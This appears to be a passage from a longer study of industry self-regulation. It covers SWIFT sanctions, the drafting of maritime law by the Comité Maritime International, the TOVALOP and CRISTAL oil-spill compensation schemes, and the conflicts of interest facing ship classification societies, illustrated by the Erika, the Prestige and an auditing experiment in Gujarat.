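The EU disconnected 13 more Russian banks in February 2025. In July it replaced the messaging ban with a ban on nearly all transactions with the affected banks and added 22 more, for a total of 45. The EU thereby tacitly admitted that a bank without SWIFT could still do business with Europeans willing to make the extra effort. In October it added five more banks and banned dealings with Russia's payment card and instant payment systems, and in February 2026 the Commission proposed adding 20 regional banks.

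SWIFT's decisions about its own service were much gentler. In November 2025 it ended the period in which banks could choose between its old payment format and an international one that carries more data. It offered to convert messages for a fee for banks that had not switched, instead of cutting them off. That September it had also announced a shared digital ledger, designed with more than 30 banks, on which they could make payments at any hour. SWIFT was competing with digital tokens that are tied to the dollar and don't need bank messages.

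Exclusions have proved harder to reverse than to impose. In June 2025 Syria, whose new government had won relief from most Western sanctions, made its first international transfer through SWIFT since its civil war began. But that August Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran. Those sanctions came back into force at the end of September, and the EU then restored its own measures against Iranian banks.

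In March 2025, during American-brokered talks on a truce in the Black Sea, Russia also demanded that SWIFT reconnect its state agricultural bank. The United States was willing to help Russia's food exporters with payments, but EU law kept the bank off the network, and the EU said it would not ease sanctions until Russia withdrew from Ukraine. Although the United States had got banks removed from SWIFT in 2018 against the EU's wishes, it could not get this one reconnected.

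## Industry drafts that became treaties: shipping

SWIFT's rules apply to a bank only while it uses SWIFT. Shipowners and merchants wanted rules that would also cover firms that had not joined any organization. They could write the rules into their contracts or persuade states to make them law. A contract was enough if everyone affected had signed one and nobody gained by leaving the rule out.

National maritime law associations founded the Comité Maritime International (CMI) in Antwerp in 1897 to make maritime law uniform. *The Work of the Comitè Maritime International* counts nine member associations by 1901. The CMI started with collisions and soon saw that a private agreement would not work (Sturley 2024, *The Hague Rules at 100*), because the owners of colliding ships usually have no contract to which an agreed clause could be added. It therefore persuaded the Belgian government to sponsor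 a diplomatic conference in Brussels in 1905, and later conferences there turned CMI drafts into treaties.

### Sharing losses by contract

Suppose a ship worth $60 million, carrying $40 million of cargo, is sinking in a storm, and the master saves it by throwing $5 million of containers overboard. Under an old rule called general average, the owners of everything at risk share the loss in proportion to the value of their property, so each bears a loss equal to 5 percent of that value. The shipowner bears $3 million and the cargo owners $2 million, including $250,000 borne by the merchant who lost the containers.

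Roman law had a version of this rule, but by the nineteenth century countries disagreed about which losses and expenses counted. According to the invitation to an 1860 conference in Glasgow, practice varied even within a single port. *General Average*, a Dutch legal study, describes what followed. The conference adopted eleven resolutions for states to enact, but the plan failed. A draft code of 126 articles failed in 1862 because its supporters hadn't settled the main principles. Conferences at York in 1864 and Antwerp in 1877 then produced shorter sets of rules. A shipowner could adopt these with one sentence in a bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for cargo, which usually contains the terms of carriage.

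The York-Antwerp Rules have worked this way ever since. A draft convention of 1888 failed, and the shipping trade opposed a draft code of 1914. Even so, *The York-Antwerp Rules*, a textbook, describes the use of the Rules as "all but universal".

They are coordination rules in the sense of the payoff table in the first section. An adjuster, the specialist who calculates the shares, has difficulty calculating them if the contracts for one voyage refer to different rules. Nobody knows before a voyage whose property the master will sacrifice, so shipowners and merchants have less to fight over then than after an accident. Insurers also pay most of the bills. The Glasgow invitation called the whole subject "merely matters of account between one set of underwriters and another".

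Firms can also fix contract terms quickly. In 1929, in a case about a ship called the Makis, an English court held that expenses on the rules' specific list also had to meet their general definition. Shipowners and insurers disliked the result and wrote the opposite into their contracts, and the 1950 revision of the rules adopted their wording. If the rules had been a treaty, every state that had ratified it would have had to agree to the change.

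The CMI has run the revisions of the York-Antwerp Rules since 1950, but it can't make anyone use them, and in the dispute over the 2004 version it had less power than the people who wrote the standard contracts. That version, adopted after lobbying by marine insurers, narrowed the losses that ship and cargo share, known as general average. Fonseca (2016), in *IUMI Welcomes Revised York-Antwerp Rules*, reports the insurers' estimate that general average adds 10 to 30 percent to the cost of an accident. But BIMCO, a shipowners' association that publishes many of the industry's standard contracts, went on recommending the 1994 version, and HFW's *York Antwerp Rules 2016* (2016) describes the 2004 rules as a failure. In May 2016 the CMI adopted a text close to the 1994 one, and BIMCO switched to it within a week.

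### The bargain over lost cargo

Liability for cargo was harder to settle by contract because the carrier wrote the contract and benefited from excluding its own liability. Under early nineteenth-century law, a carrier had to pay for lost or damaged cargo unless it proved that one of four causes, such as an act of God, was responsible and that it had not been negligent. British courts later let carriers contract out of this liability, even when they were negligent. *Shipping Law*, another textbook, says that shipowners used their stronger market position to impose very wide exclusions of liability on merchants.

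The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers and merchants, published a model bill of lading in 1882, but the trade didn't adopt it. The association proposed a set of voluntary rules in 1885 and withdrew them two years later. Countries with more cargo than ships then legislated: the United States in 1893, New Zealand in 1903, Australia in 1904 and Canada in 1910. In 1921 the British government, under pressure from the dominions, promised similar legislation for the whole empire.

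After that promise, British shipowners still preferred freedom of contract, but if they had to accept regulation at home, they wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules. In May 1921 the Association's maritime committee agreed to draft uniform rules based on the Canadian act. The drafting group included carriers, merchants, insurers and the bankers who lent money against bills of lading. Sir Norman Hill, for the carriers, and James McConechy, for the cargo owners, dominated the group and had a text within a month. After four days of debate at The Hague that September, the committee adopted the Hague Rules unanimously. The Comité Maritime International (CMI) credits itself with this draft in *The Dossier*, but Sturley, who compiled the records of the negotiations, finds that the CMI took over only in 1922.

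The bargain is easiest to follow in the final treaty, the *International Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1924).

Before the voyage begins, the carrier must use due diligence to make the ship seaworthy, crew and equip it properly, and make the holds fit for the cargo. The older law had required a seaworthy ship no matter how careful the owner had been, and Australia's act still did. The carrier must also load, stow and look after the cargo "properly and carefully". If the merchant asks, the carrier must issue a bill of lading that records the quantity and apparent condition of the goods. The bill counts as evidence against the carrier unless the carrier proves otherwise.

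The clause that mattered most to merchants voids any term in a bill of lading that reduces carriers' duties under the new rules. Without it, carriers could have printed their old exclusions below those rules.

In return, the carriers got seventeen exemptions, including war, strikes and the dangers of the sea. The first excuses the carrier when its master or crew are negligent "in the navigation or in the management of the ship". The convention also limits the carrier's liability to £100 per package unless the merchant declared a higher value before shipment, and gives the merchant one year to sue.

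An owner ships a crate of machinery worth £500 without declaring its value. If the crew stows it badly and it is crushed, the owner recovers £100. The owner recovers the same amount if the ship sinks because nobody checked a rotten hatch cover before departure, but nothing if the ship sinks because an officer misread the chart.

Defenders of the navigation exemption argued that a shipowner could not supervise a master at sea and had its own ship at stake, so it already had reason to hire competent officers. Merchants also mostly insured their cargo anyway. These are decent arguments, but they don't explain why the merchant's insurer should pay for a mistake by the carrier's employee. The exemption is better understood as a concession that cargo owners made in exchange for the other clauses.

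Merchants gained minimum protection that no carrier could remove, although those who shipped from Australia already had better protection. Carriers gained a limit on their liability, and their rivals were bound by the same rules. Bankers and insurers gained documents they could rely on. The rules didn't entrench existing carriers, since they didn't keep new shipping lines out, but they did leave cargo owners with a cost that the older law had put on carriers. Inflation then helped carriers further by reducing the real value of the liability limit. The American limit is still the $500 that Congress set in 1936, when it was worth more than $11,000 in today's money.

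### How states adopted the Hague Rules

The 1921 text was voluntary. British merchants wanted the legislation the government had promised them, and the Board of Trade announced it would introduce a bill modelled on Canada's. Hill and a lawyer for the merchants then worked out a compromise based on the Hague text. The CMI revised it in London in October 1922 and put it into a form states could adopt.

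Six days after the London meeting ended, a diplomatic conference opened in Brussels with the CMI's president in the chair. Almost all the delegates from the major maritime countries had attended the CMI's meeting as individuals. A committee of the conference proposed hardly any changes in substance, on the grounds that those "personally engaged in the business to be regulated" had written the text. The full conference changed the rules on giving notice of a claim and the time limit for suing. A year later the committee added a clause that tied the £100 to the value of gold. States signed the convention in August 1924. It changed very little of what the rules required but made them compulsory for carriers.

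Britain passed its act three weeks before the signing ceremony. In the United States, members of Congress introduced eight bills between 1923 and 1930, but none reached a vote. A few merchants opposed them because they hoped for something better. Sturley thinks the subject was too technical for politicians to judge for themselves, so Congress would act only if every interested group agreed. This gave a veto to every organised group, but not to people who had no organisation. The opponents accepted a compromise in 1930, but the Depression delayed the act until 1936.

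France and Italy had been waiting for other countries to commit, and some British shipowners wanted Britain's act repealed because so few had done so. Once the United States joined, the remaining maritime powers followed within about two years. Ratifying the convention was a coordination problem, since a state gained little from uniform rules that its trading partners did not share.

States adopted the draft partly because it saved them work and had the consent of the groups most likely to oppose it. But those groups reached agreement only after governments had started to legislate without them. The International Law Association had failed twice in the 1880s with much the same idea, when there was no threat of legislation.

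### Two attempts to replace it

By the 1960s many former colonies had their own trade policies, and most of them owned far more cargo than ships. UNCTAD, the UN's body for trade and development, began to examine whether the Hague Rules were fair to cargo owners, particularly in developing countries. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) prepared the Hamburg Rules of 1978 at UNCTAD's request. These dropped the navigation exemption and presumed the carrier was at fault unless it could show it had taken all reasonable measures. The CMI had meanwhile produced a more modest update, the Hague-Visby Rules, which mainly raised the limits on carriers' liability.

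In the table, SDR stands for special drawing right, an International Monetary Fund unit based on several currencies and worth roughly $1.40. The later treaties also set limits by weight, which apply if they give a higher figure.

| Treaty | First draft | Limit per package | Navigation exemption | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Rules, 1924 | International Law Association | £100 | Yes | 89, though some states have since left |
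| Hague-Visby Rules, 1968 | CMI | 10,000 gold francs, later 666.67 SDR | Yes | 29 |
| Hamburg Rules, 1978 | UNCITRAL | 835 SDR | No | 36 |
| Rotterdam Rules, 2008 | CMI | 875 SDR | No | 5, not in force |

The figures for the two older treaties come from the CMI and date from 2023. UNCITRAL lists Ecuador as the newest party to the Hamburg Rules, which took effect there in August 2026. The other parties include Egypt, Nigeria and Chile, but none of the largest trading economies. The United States, Germany and France signed the Rules but never ratified them. China wrote its own maritime code, which borrows from several of the treaties.

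The CMI tried to restore uniformity by giving UNCITRAL a draft in 2001. Governments negotiated over it until 2008 and produced the Rotterdam Rules. In return for giving up the navigation exemption, shipowners could agree on lower liability with customers who ship in volume, which brought back some of the old freedom of contract. European associations of shippers and freight forwarders objected in 2009.

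The Rotterdam Rules need twenty ratifications and were still not in force in September 2026 (UNCITRAL, 2026). Spain, Togo, the Republic of the Congo, Cameroon and Benin have ratified or acceded, the last of them in 2019 (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Carriage of Goods*). Norway, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands have passed laws that would let them ratify, but they are waiting for their main trading partners to do so, as France and Italy once did. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Promoting Maritime Treaty Ratification* (2025), a campaign it runs with the CMI, still urges governments to join.

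The Hamburg Rules had the support of many states but not of the shipping industry, while the Rotterdam Rules had the support of most shipowners but few states. Shipowners settled on the Hague Rules in 1921 because they were threatened with national laws they considered worse, and neither later convention had such a threat behind it. Today's mixture of regimes costs shipowners money, but they can tolerate it. The CMI describes a case in which machinery worth millions shifted in a ship's hold in the Bay of Biscay. The parties went as far as England's Court of Appeal over whether a clause naming the Hague Rules meant the original or the amended version, with about $200,000 at stake.

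### After the Torrey Canyon

In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon hit rocks off Cornwall, and its oil washed up on the coasts of England, the Channel Islands and France. *A Progress Report on the International Convention on Civil Liability* (1975) reports that the British and French governments spent over $16 million on the clean-up. The ship flew the Liberian flag, belonged to a Bermudan subsidiary of an American company, and was on charter to BP. The governments struggled to work out whom they could sue and where, and eventually settled for much less than they had spent.

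Oil spills raised the same problem as collisions, since a coastal town has no contract with a passing tanker. The oil companies solved it without a treaty by having tanker owners promise each other that they would pay strangers for pollution. Seven companies, among them BP, Shell and Esso, drew up the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP), which took effect in October 1969, when half the world's tanker tonnage had joined. The share reached 80 percent within six months, according to *Celebrating 50 years* (2018), a history of ITOPF, the federation that ran the scheme. *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977) puts TOVALOP's coverage by 1977 at 98 percent of tankers outside the communist countries.

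Oil companies hired many of the tankers they used, and their contracts commonly required the ship to be in TOVALOP. The American Club's *Circular No. 1/97* (1997) mentions this practice as it was ending. Some ports also asked for the certificate. An independent owner who refused to join would have had trouble finding cargo, so the oil companies' business made a formally voluntary scheme hard to avoid.

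### How the schemes paid

Under TOVALOP, the owner of a tanker that spilled oil either cleaned it up or reimbursed governments that did. Governments did not have to prove fault. The owner's insurer, usually a mutual club that shipowners run for themselves, covered the cost. The original limit was $100 per ton of the ship's size, up to $10 million.

In 1971 the oil companies added a second layer of compensation, the Contract Regarding an Interim Supplement to Tanker Liability for Oil Pollution (CRISTAL). Companies that received oil funded it, and it paid when the owner's share ran out.

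The last version of Cristal Limited's *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution* (CRISTAL) ran from 1994 to 1997. Under it, a tanker's owner paid claims up to 3 million SDR plus 420 SDR for each ton above 5,000, with a maximum of 59.7 million. The owner and CRISTAL together paid up to 32 million SDR plus 652 SDR for each ton above 5,000, with a maximum of 120 million. For a 50,000-ton tanker, the owner's limit was 3 million + 420 × 45,000 = 21.9 million SDR, and the combined limit was 32 million + 652 × 45,000 = 61.3 million. If valid claims came to 50 million, the owner paid 21.9 million and CRISTAL paid the other 28.1 million. If they came to 80 million, CRISTAL paid only enough to bring the total to 61.3 million, and the claimants shared the shortfall.

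States were setting up the same two layers of compensation. The Civil Liability Convention of 1969 made tanker owners liable without fault up to a limit, required them to carry insurance, and let victims sue the insurer directly. The 1971 Fund Convention set up a fund that charged companies receiving more than 150,000 tons of oil a year. Temple, Barker & Sloane's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Possible U.S. Adherence to Two International Conventions* (1983), a study for the US Coast Guard, compared the limits at the exchange rates of late 1982.

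| Layer | Industry scheme | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker owner | TOVALOP: $16.8 million | Civil Liability Convention: $15.4 million |
| Total, including the oil companies' layer | CRISTAL: $36 million | Fund Convention: about $49.6 million |

The study found that only two of 146 major spills between 1970 and 1980 cost more than the Fund's limit. One was the Amoco Cadiz, which spilled 223,000 tonnes off Brittany in 1978. French claimants got around the limits by suing the Amoco companies in the United States, where they eventually won about $200 million.

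### Gap, model or delay

The first convention came into force in June 1975 and the second in 1978, so for almost six years TOVALOP was the only international arrangement under which governments could expect payment. Even in 1977, only 32 countries had ratified the Civil Liability Convention. But the first TOVALOP agreement reimbursed clean-up, not losses such as a fisherman's oiled nets, and CRISTAL paid only after claimants had tried their other remedies.

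ITOPF says that the two schemes provided the basis for the conventions. The dates make this doubtful. The UN's maritime organisation started work on a convention soon after the spill, and the November 1969 conference that adopted the first treaty drew on the organisation's draft and one from the CMI. The same conference ordered the study that led to the Fund, more than a year before CRISTAL existed. There is better evidence that the treaties influenced the schemes. Bessemer Clark's *The Future of TOVALOP* describes how owners and insurers rewrote TOVALOP in 1978 to mirror the Civil Liability Convention. The industry's main contribution to the treaties was probably to show that insurers would cover this kind of liability.

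Whether the schemes delayed stricter law is harder to judge. The best evidence comes from the United States, which signed both conventions but ratified neither. TOVALOP and CRISTAL covered almost all the oil arriving there by sea, so the country gave up little by delaying. But the Senate's foreign relations committee had held back the first treaty largely because it thought the liability limits were too low. After the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed its own act, with a limit of $1,200 per ton for large tankers, more than seven times the 1969 convention's.

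Under one clause of CRISTAL's contract, a claimant who first took money from any other fund financed by levies on oil companies, apart from the treaty fund, lost the right to be paid by CRISTAL. The companies understandably did not want to pay twice, but the clause also gave victims a reason to avoid any such fund that a national or state government had created. Another clause helped the treaties by reimbursing members for what they paid into the intergovernmental fund after a spill of members' oil, so a company lost less when the country it operated in ratified.

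Members voted in November 1996 to end TOVALOP, and both schemes stopped on 20 February 1997. New versions of the conventions, with higher limits, had come into force the year before, and the owners no longer thought the schemes were worth their cost. Countries that had not joined the conventions lost their cover. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hole appears in tanker spill cover* (1997) quotes an insurance firm's warning that nobody was sure what would happen after the next spill.

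Tanker owners returned to voluntary agreements less than a decade later. After large spills off France and Spain, some states wanted to reopen the conventions and make shipowners bear more of the cost. The owners' insurers offered two contracts. Gard (2005), one of those insurers, described them as a way to split the total cost equally between shipowners and oil receivers over time. The Fund's member states dropped the revision in October 2005. Since then, shipowners have paid more than the treaties alone would require, under terms their own insurers wrote.

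## Inspectors paid by those they inspect: ship classification

Under the Hague Rules, a carrier must use due diligence to make its ship seaworthy. A merchant shipping cargo can seldom check this, because the weak points of an old hull are mostly inside its tanks. Private bodies called classification societies write technical rules for ships, inspect ships against them, and withdraw their certificates from ships that fail. Many of the rules are restraint rules, since an owner saves money by putting off repairs to steel that customers never see. The societies can enforce them because a ship without a certificate has trouble finding insurance or cargo, but the owner chooses the society and pays its fees.

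### How a ship gets its class

Insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee in 1760 to find out which ships were worth covering. Its oldest surviving register covers 1764 to 1766. According to *Classification societies* (2022), a paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), the register graded each hull A, E, I, O or U, and its equipment G, M or B, for good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced G, M and B, which is where the expression "A1" comes from.

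Insurers paid for the first registers by subscription and kept them to themselves, so the grades served the people who would lose money if a grade was too generous. Shipowners who thought the grades unfair published their own register from 1799. The competition nearly ruined both registers, and they merged in 1834 into a society whose committee included shipowners as well as insurers. Bureau Veritas had started in Antwerp in 1828, and Italian, American and Norwegian societies followed in the 1860s.

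Today a ship is either "in class" or out of it. For a new ship, the society first checks the design plans. Its surveyors visit the factories that make the steel and the engine, inspect the work in the shipyard and attend the sea trials. After delivery, the ship enters a five-year cycle. A surveyor inspects it every year, which takes from a few hours to a few days, and examines it more closely about halfway through the cycle. The cycle ends with a special survey, which can take weeks. Surveyors go into the tanks and use ultrasound to measure how much the steel has thinned from corrosion. If they find a defect, they set a deadline for the repair, and the society can suspend or withdraw class if the owner misses it.

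Even a special survey covers only a sample of the structure. Class rules don't cover crew size or lifeboats, and the society relies on the owner to report damage between visits. IACS therefore insists that a certificate attests only that a ship complies with the society's rules and is no warranty that the ship is safe.

### How societies gained public power

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the state where its owner registered it, and international treaties make that state responsible for certifying its safety. Some of the largest registers, such as those of Panama and Liberia, belong to states that could not staff inspections in ports worldwide. The treaties let flag states delegate inspections and certification, and most of this work goes to classification societies. A society's surveyor therefore often checks a ship against the society's own rules for the owner and against the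 treaties for the flag state in the same visit. Since 1998 the main safety treaty has also required a ship's structure to follow the rules of a society that its flag state recognises, or equivalent national standards.

In Green's terms, the societies first built entrepreneurial authority and then also received delegated authority. States needed them because the societies already had surveyors and technical knowledge.

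In a 1930 treaty on how heavily owners may load a ship, states also recommended that the societies make their strength standards as uniform as possible. Seven leading societies founded IACS in 1968, and a year later it gained consultative status at what is now the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. More than 50 organisations offer some kind of classification, but IACS members class over 90 percent of the tonnage in international trade.

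IACS makes two main kinds of technical rule. Its Unified Requirements are minimum standards that members write into their own rulebooks. A member may set stricter standards, or opt out of a requirement if its governing body objects and it gives technical reasons. Members cannot opt out of Common Rules. The first Common Rules cover the hulls of bulk carriers and double-hulled oil tankers ordered since April 2006. Steel is a large part of a ship's cost, so a society that required less of it could attract shipyards, and a common minimum removed that advantage.

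Members must also pass an audit of their quality systems by outside certification bodies. An IACS committee maintains the audit scheme. According to IACS (2022), its advisers are senior industry representatives and an observer from the International Maritime Organization.

### The owner as customer

A classification society has a commercial interest in keeping its clients, although the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) describes it as independent because it has no commercial interest in designing, building, owning or insuring ships. Suppose an owner pays a society $50,000 a year in fees for each of twenty ships, and a surveyor orders $2 million of new steel for one of them. The owner can threaten to take all twenty ships, and $1 million a year in fees, to a rival. The society also has a reputation to protect, but most neglected ships don't sink, and it would certainly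 lose the fees if the owner left.

IACS tries to stop owners from avoiding repairs by switching societies. When a ship moves between members, the new society must get the ship's records from the old one, and the owner must first finish overdue surveys and repairs. This blocks the easiest way to avoid repairs, but an owner can still look for a more lenient surveyor at the next survey, or for a society outside IACS.

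### The Erika

The tanker Erika, built in 1975 and registered in Malta, changed classification society in 1998, from Bureau Veritas to the Italian firm RINA. In December 1999 its hull failed in a storm in the Bay of Biscay, and it sank with much of its 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The oil fouled several hundred kilometres of French coast. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2010), RINA had also certified the company that managed the ship's upkeep.

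French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution, along with the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, and the heads of the companies that owned and managed it. The courts fined RINA and Total €375,000 each, but the damages came to about €200 million. The Cour de cassation (2012), France's highest court for such cases, upheld RINA's conviction and its liability.

The same ruling covered a second failed inspection. Like most oil companies, Total had its own procedure for vetting tankers. According to the summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of shipping judgments, the court held that proper vetting would have shown that the Erika was unfit for the Atlantic in winter storms and that its class certificate was overdue for renewal. The Civil Liability Convention protects a charterer from claims unless it acted recklessly, knowing that damage would probably result. The appeal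 court had found Total merely negligent, but the Cour de cassation found it reckless and made it pay too.

### The Prestige

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had classed the Prestige, a Bahamas-registered tanker, since its launch in 1976. The ship's structure failed off north-western Spain in November 2002, six months after its last annual survey. The Spanish authorities refused it shelter and had it towed out to sea (ITIC, *Prestige*), and it sank six days later. The spill was about 63,000 tons (gCaptain, *ABS Cleared in 'Prestige' Liability Suit*, 2012).

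Spain sued ABS in New York, and the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), sets out evidence that shows in unusual detail how societies compete. In February 2000, two months after the Erika sank, ABS proposed that the leading societies tighten their rules for old tankers, and its press release called for the changes immediately. The other societies rejected or postponed some of the proposals and weakened others. ABS did not adopt any of the proposals on its own, though IACS's minimum standards did not prevent it from doing so.

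One proposal required two surveyors at every special survey of an older ship. It took effect for large tankers on 1 July 2001, six weeks after the Prestige passed its last special survey, at which no more than one surveyor was ever present at a time. The societies never agreed to another proposal, which would have made a computer analysis of metal fatigue compulsory for older ships. A subsidiary of ABS sold such an analysis, so rival societies may have doubted ABS's motives.

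This is what one would expect from the safety-testing example in the first section, because a society that alone demanded more work would have driven owners to its competitors. The ruling does not establish that ABS held back for that reason, and the judges saw no evidence that surveys without the computer analysis were obviously dangerous. ABS's proposal for yearly inspections of ballast tanks also would not have covered the tank that Spain blamed for the wreck.

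Spain also pointed to a dispute in Dubai in 2000, when, it said, ABS supervisors failed to support one of their surveyors against the ship's operators. The conflict of interest would be expected to lead to incidents like this. But Spain had built its case on decisions at ABS's American headquarters and had no evidence that anyone there was involved, so the court did not examine the incident further.

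### Opposite results in court

The judges in New York ruled for ABS in August 2012, four weeks before the French court ruled against RINA. They assumed, without deciding, that a classification society owes a duty to a coastal state, and held that Spain had too little evidence of recklessness to go to trial. Spain had already conceded that societies should not have to pay for ordinary negligence.

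American courts have been reluctant to hold societies liable even to their own clients. In 1993 the same appeals court ruled against a cruise line that had sued ABS for $264 million over a ship ABS had inspected for about $85,000. A society that had to cover such losses would in effect be an insurer and would have to charge as insurers do. But this protection also means that a careless society risks little money.

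France's claim against ABS over the Prestige got further than Spain's. ABS argued that it shared the immunity of the Bahamas, for which it had certified the ship. The Cour de cassation (2019) held that classing a ship and certifying it for a flag state are separate activities, and that the state's immunity can cover only certification. France's suit could go ahead because it concerned classification. In 2020, in a case against RINA over a ferry that sank in the Red Sea, the EU's Court of Justice treated even certification as ordinary business unless it involved real public powers.

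The societies owed much of their importance to states, and ABS then tried to use that link to protect itself from lawsuits. The French distinction between classing a ship and certifying it for a state makes this harder, but it is awkward to apply because one surveyor often does both jobs on the same day.

### The EU's rules after the Erika

The EU tightened its rules on classification societies in 2001 and again in 2009, the second time through a group of laws called the Erika III package. A society now needs EU recognition to certify ships for member states. EU officials assess each recognised society at least every two years, and the European Commission can fine it up to 5 percent of its relevant turnover or withdraw its recognition. The recognised societies also had to set up an independent body to certify their quality systems.

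These powers matter even to societies based elsewhere, since all the large ones need to keep the Greek and Maltese fleets as clients. But under the EU's rules, owners still choose among the recognised societies and pay the one they choose.

### Letting outsiders into the rule-making

While one part of the Commission was making societies stricter, another was investigating them for shutting out competitors. Flag states and insurers favoured IACS members, which put other societies at a disadvantage. The Commission was concerned that IACS kept those societies from joining, from taking part in the working groups that drafted its rules, and from seeing the technical papers behind those rules. According to European Sources Online, the Commission thought this would have hindered their entry into the market.

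IACS disputed this assessment but offered five-year commitments (European Commission, 2009). It would publish objective membership criteria, open its working groups to non-members, and give them full access to its technical resolutions and background documents. The Commission accepted the commitments in October 2009. Neelie Kroes, the competition commissioner, said the decision "opens up the ship classification market" (Agence Europe, *Commission accepts IACS pledges on ship classification*).

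The settlement was mild, though. IACS paid no fine and admitted no illegal behaviour (Foo 2009, *EU regulators set to close antitrust case against IACS*). One member told Lloyd's List that IACS would keep its exclusive membership (*IACS strikes deal with Brussels, says Salerno*). However, the Indian, Croatian and Polish societies joined within about two years, so the criteria seem to have let in some outsiders.

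The old arrangement looks at least partly like entrenchment, because withholding technical papers did nothing for safety. A demanding entry test is easier to defend, because societies with low standards would attract owners who want to avoid repairs, and IACS is more useful to insurers if it keeps such societies out. The commitments tried to reduce the entrenchment without lowering the entry standard, by keeping the test and publishing it.

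### Who checks the societies

Port authorities can inspect any foreign ship that calls and detain a faulty one until its owner repairs it. European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum agreement. They publish a yearly table that rates each classification society by how often inspectors detained ships for faults they attributed to the society. A ship classed by a highly rated society can qualify for fewer inspections, so owners have a reason to prefer strict societies. But most of the big societies are in the top band, so the table does little to distinguish them.

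Port inspectors see a ship for a few hours, usually with cargo in its tanks, so they are better at spotting broken equipment than thin steel. In 1997 ABS had the Prestige on an internal watch list of ships that ports had repeatedly detained, and told its surveyors to take extra care with them. The Prestige was off the list by the end of 2000.

Insurers have a harsher sanction. A standard clause in London hull policies ends the cover automatically if a ship loses its class, or if the owner changes classification society without the insurer's agreement. But insurers mostly learn about a ship's condition from the society, so they can punish the loss of a certificate more easily than they can tell whether a society should have withdrawn one.

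Societies differ in the ships they pass. Pierre Cariou and two other economists analysed about 26,500 port inspections around the Indian Ocean from 2002 to 2006. They found in 2009 that a ship's age and its society were among the best predictors of detention. The reason is harder to establish. A lax society may pass bad ships, but owners of bad ships may also seek out certain societies, and inspectors may look harder at ships whose society has a poor record.

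### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

It would take an experiment to separate the effect of the payment arrangement from these other causes. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports one on factories, rather than ships, in the Indian state of Gujarat.

From 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. An auditing firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements at all.

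The researchers worked with the board on all 473 plants subject to audits in two industrial regions. They left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

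Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors often reported figures just below the limit, which would satisfy the board without looking suspiciously low.

| Share of particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
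|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the old reports were bad because of the auditors' incentives, not because of incompetence.

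Six months after the last audits, these plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The board mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect is uncertain, since capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11.

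The researchers changed the assignment, pay and checking of auditors together, so they can't tell how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at once, so there was no comparison group. The researchers also warn that the improvement might fade after two years, for instance if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

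### What the trial means for ships

Duflo and colleagues believe that the same conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, which would include the audits some AI companies have proposed for themselves. Ship inspection probably isn't as bad as Gujarat's audits were at the start, because classification societies do send surveyors, and a dozen large societies have more reputation to lose than a small auditing firm. The researchers think concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but say recent American experience shows this isn't enough without public oversight.

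Random assignment would also have a bigger drawback in shipping, because a society that has classed a ship since its launch knows its plans and repair history, which a newly assigned society would have to learn. The researchers suggest assigning auditors for longer periods where such knowledge matters. Port inspections already resemble the repeat measurements, but inspectors rarely see inside a tank, and surveyors' pay does not depend on whether their findings match the inspectors'.

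The greatest difference is that one government had authority over every plant. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors for its regular audits in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) wrote it into national rules. The ministry left auditors' fees to later guidelines, and the rules still mention audits that a project's developer commissions, so firms in some places may still choose and pay their own auditors.

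Unlike a factory, a shipowner that dislikes its auditor can move to another regulator, by registering the ship under another flag. Random assignment of surveyors would therefore need most of the large flag states to act together, or a few large importers to demand it of every ship that enters their ports. The EU used its ports in this way after the single-hull tankers Erika and Prestige sank, when it banned single-hull tankers in stages, whatever flag they flew.

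## When rules protect established firms: telecommunications

IACS's closed technical papers and Verisign's hold on .com both look like entrenchment, meaning rules that protect established firms from competitors, by design or in effect, without a matching public benefit. The evidence of entrenchment is unusually good in telecommunications, because regulators have published what the established firms charged one another and, in one case, what they wrote in private emails.

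### Telling entrenchment from scale

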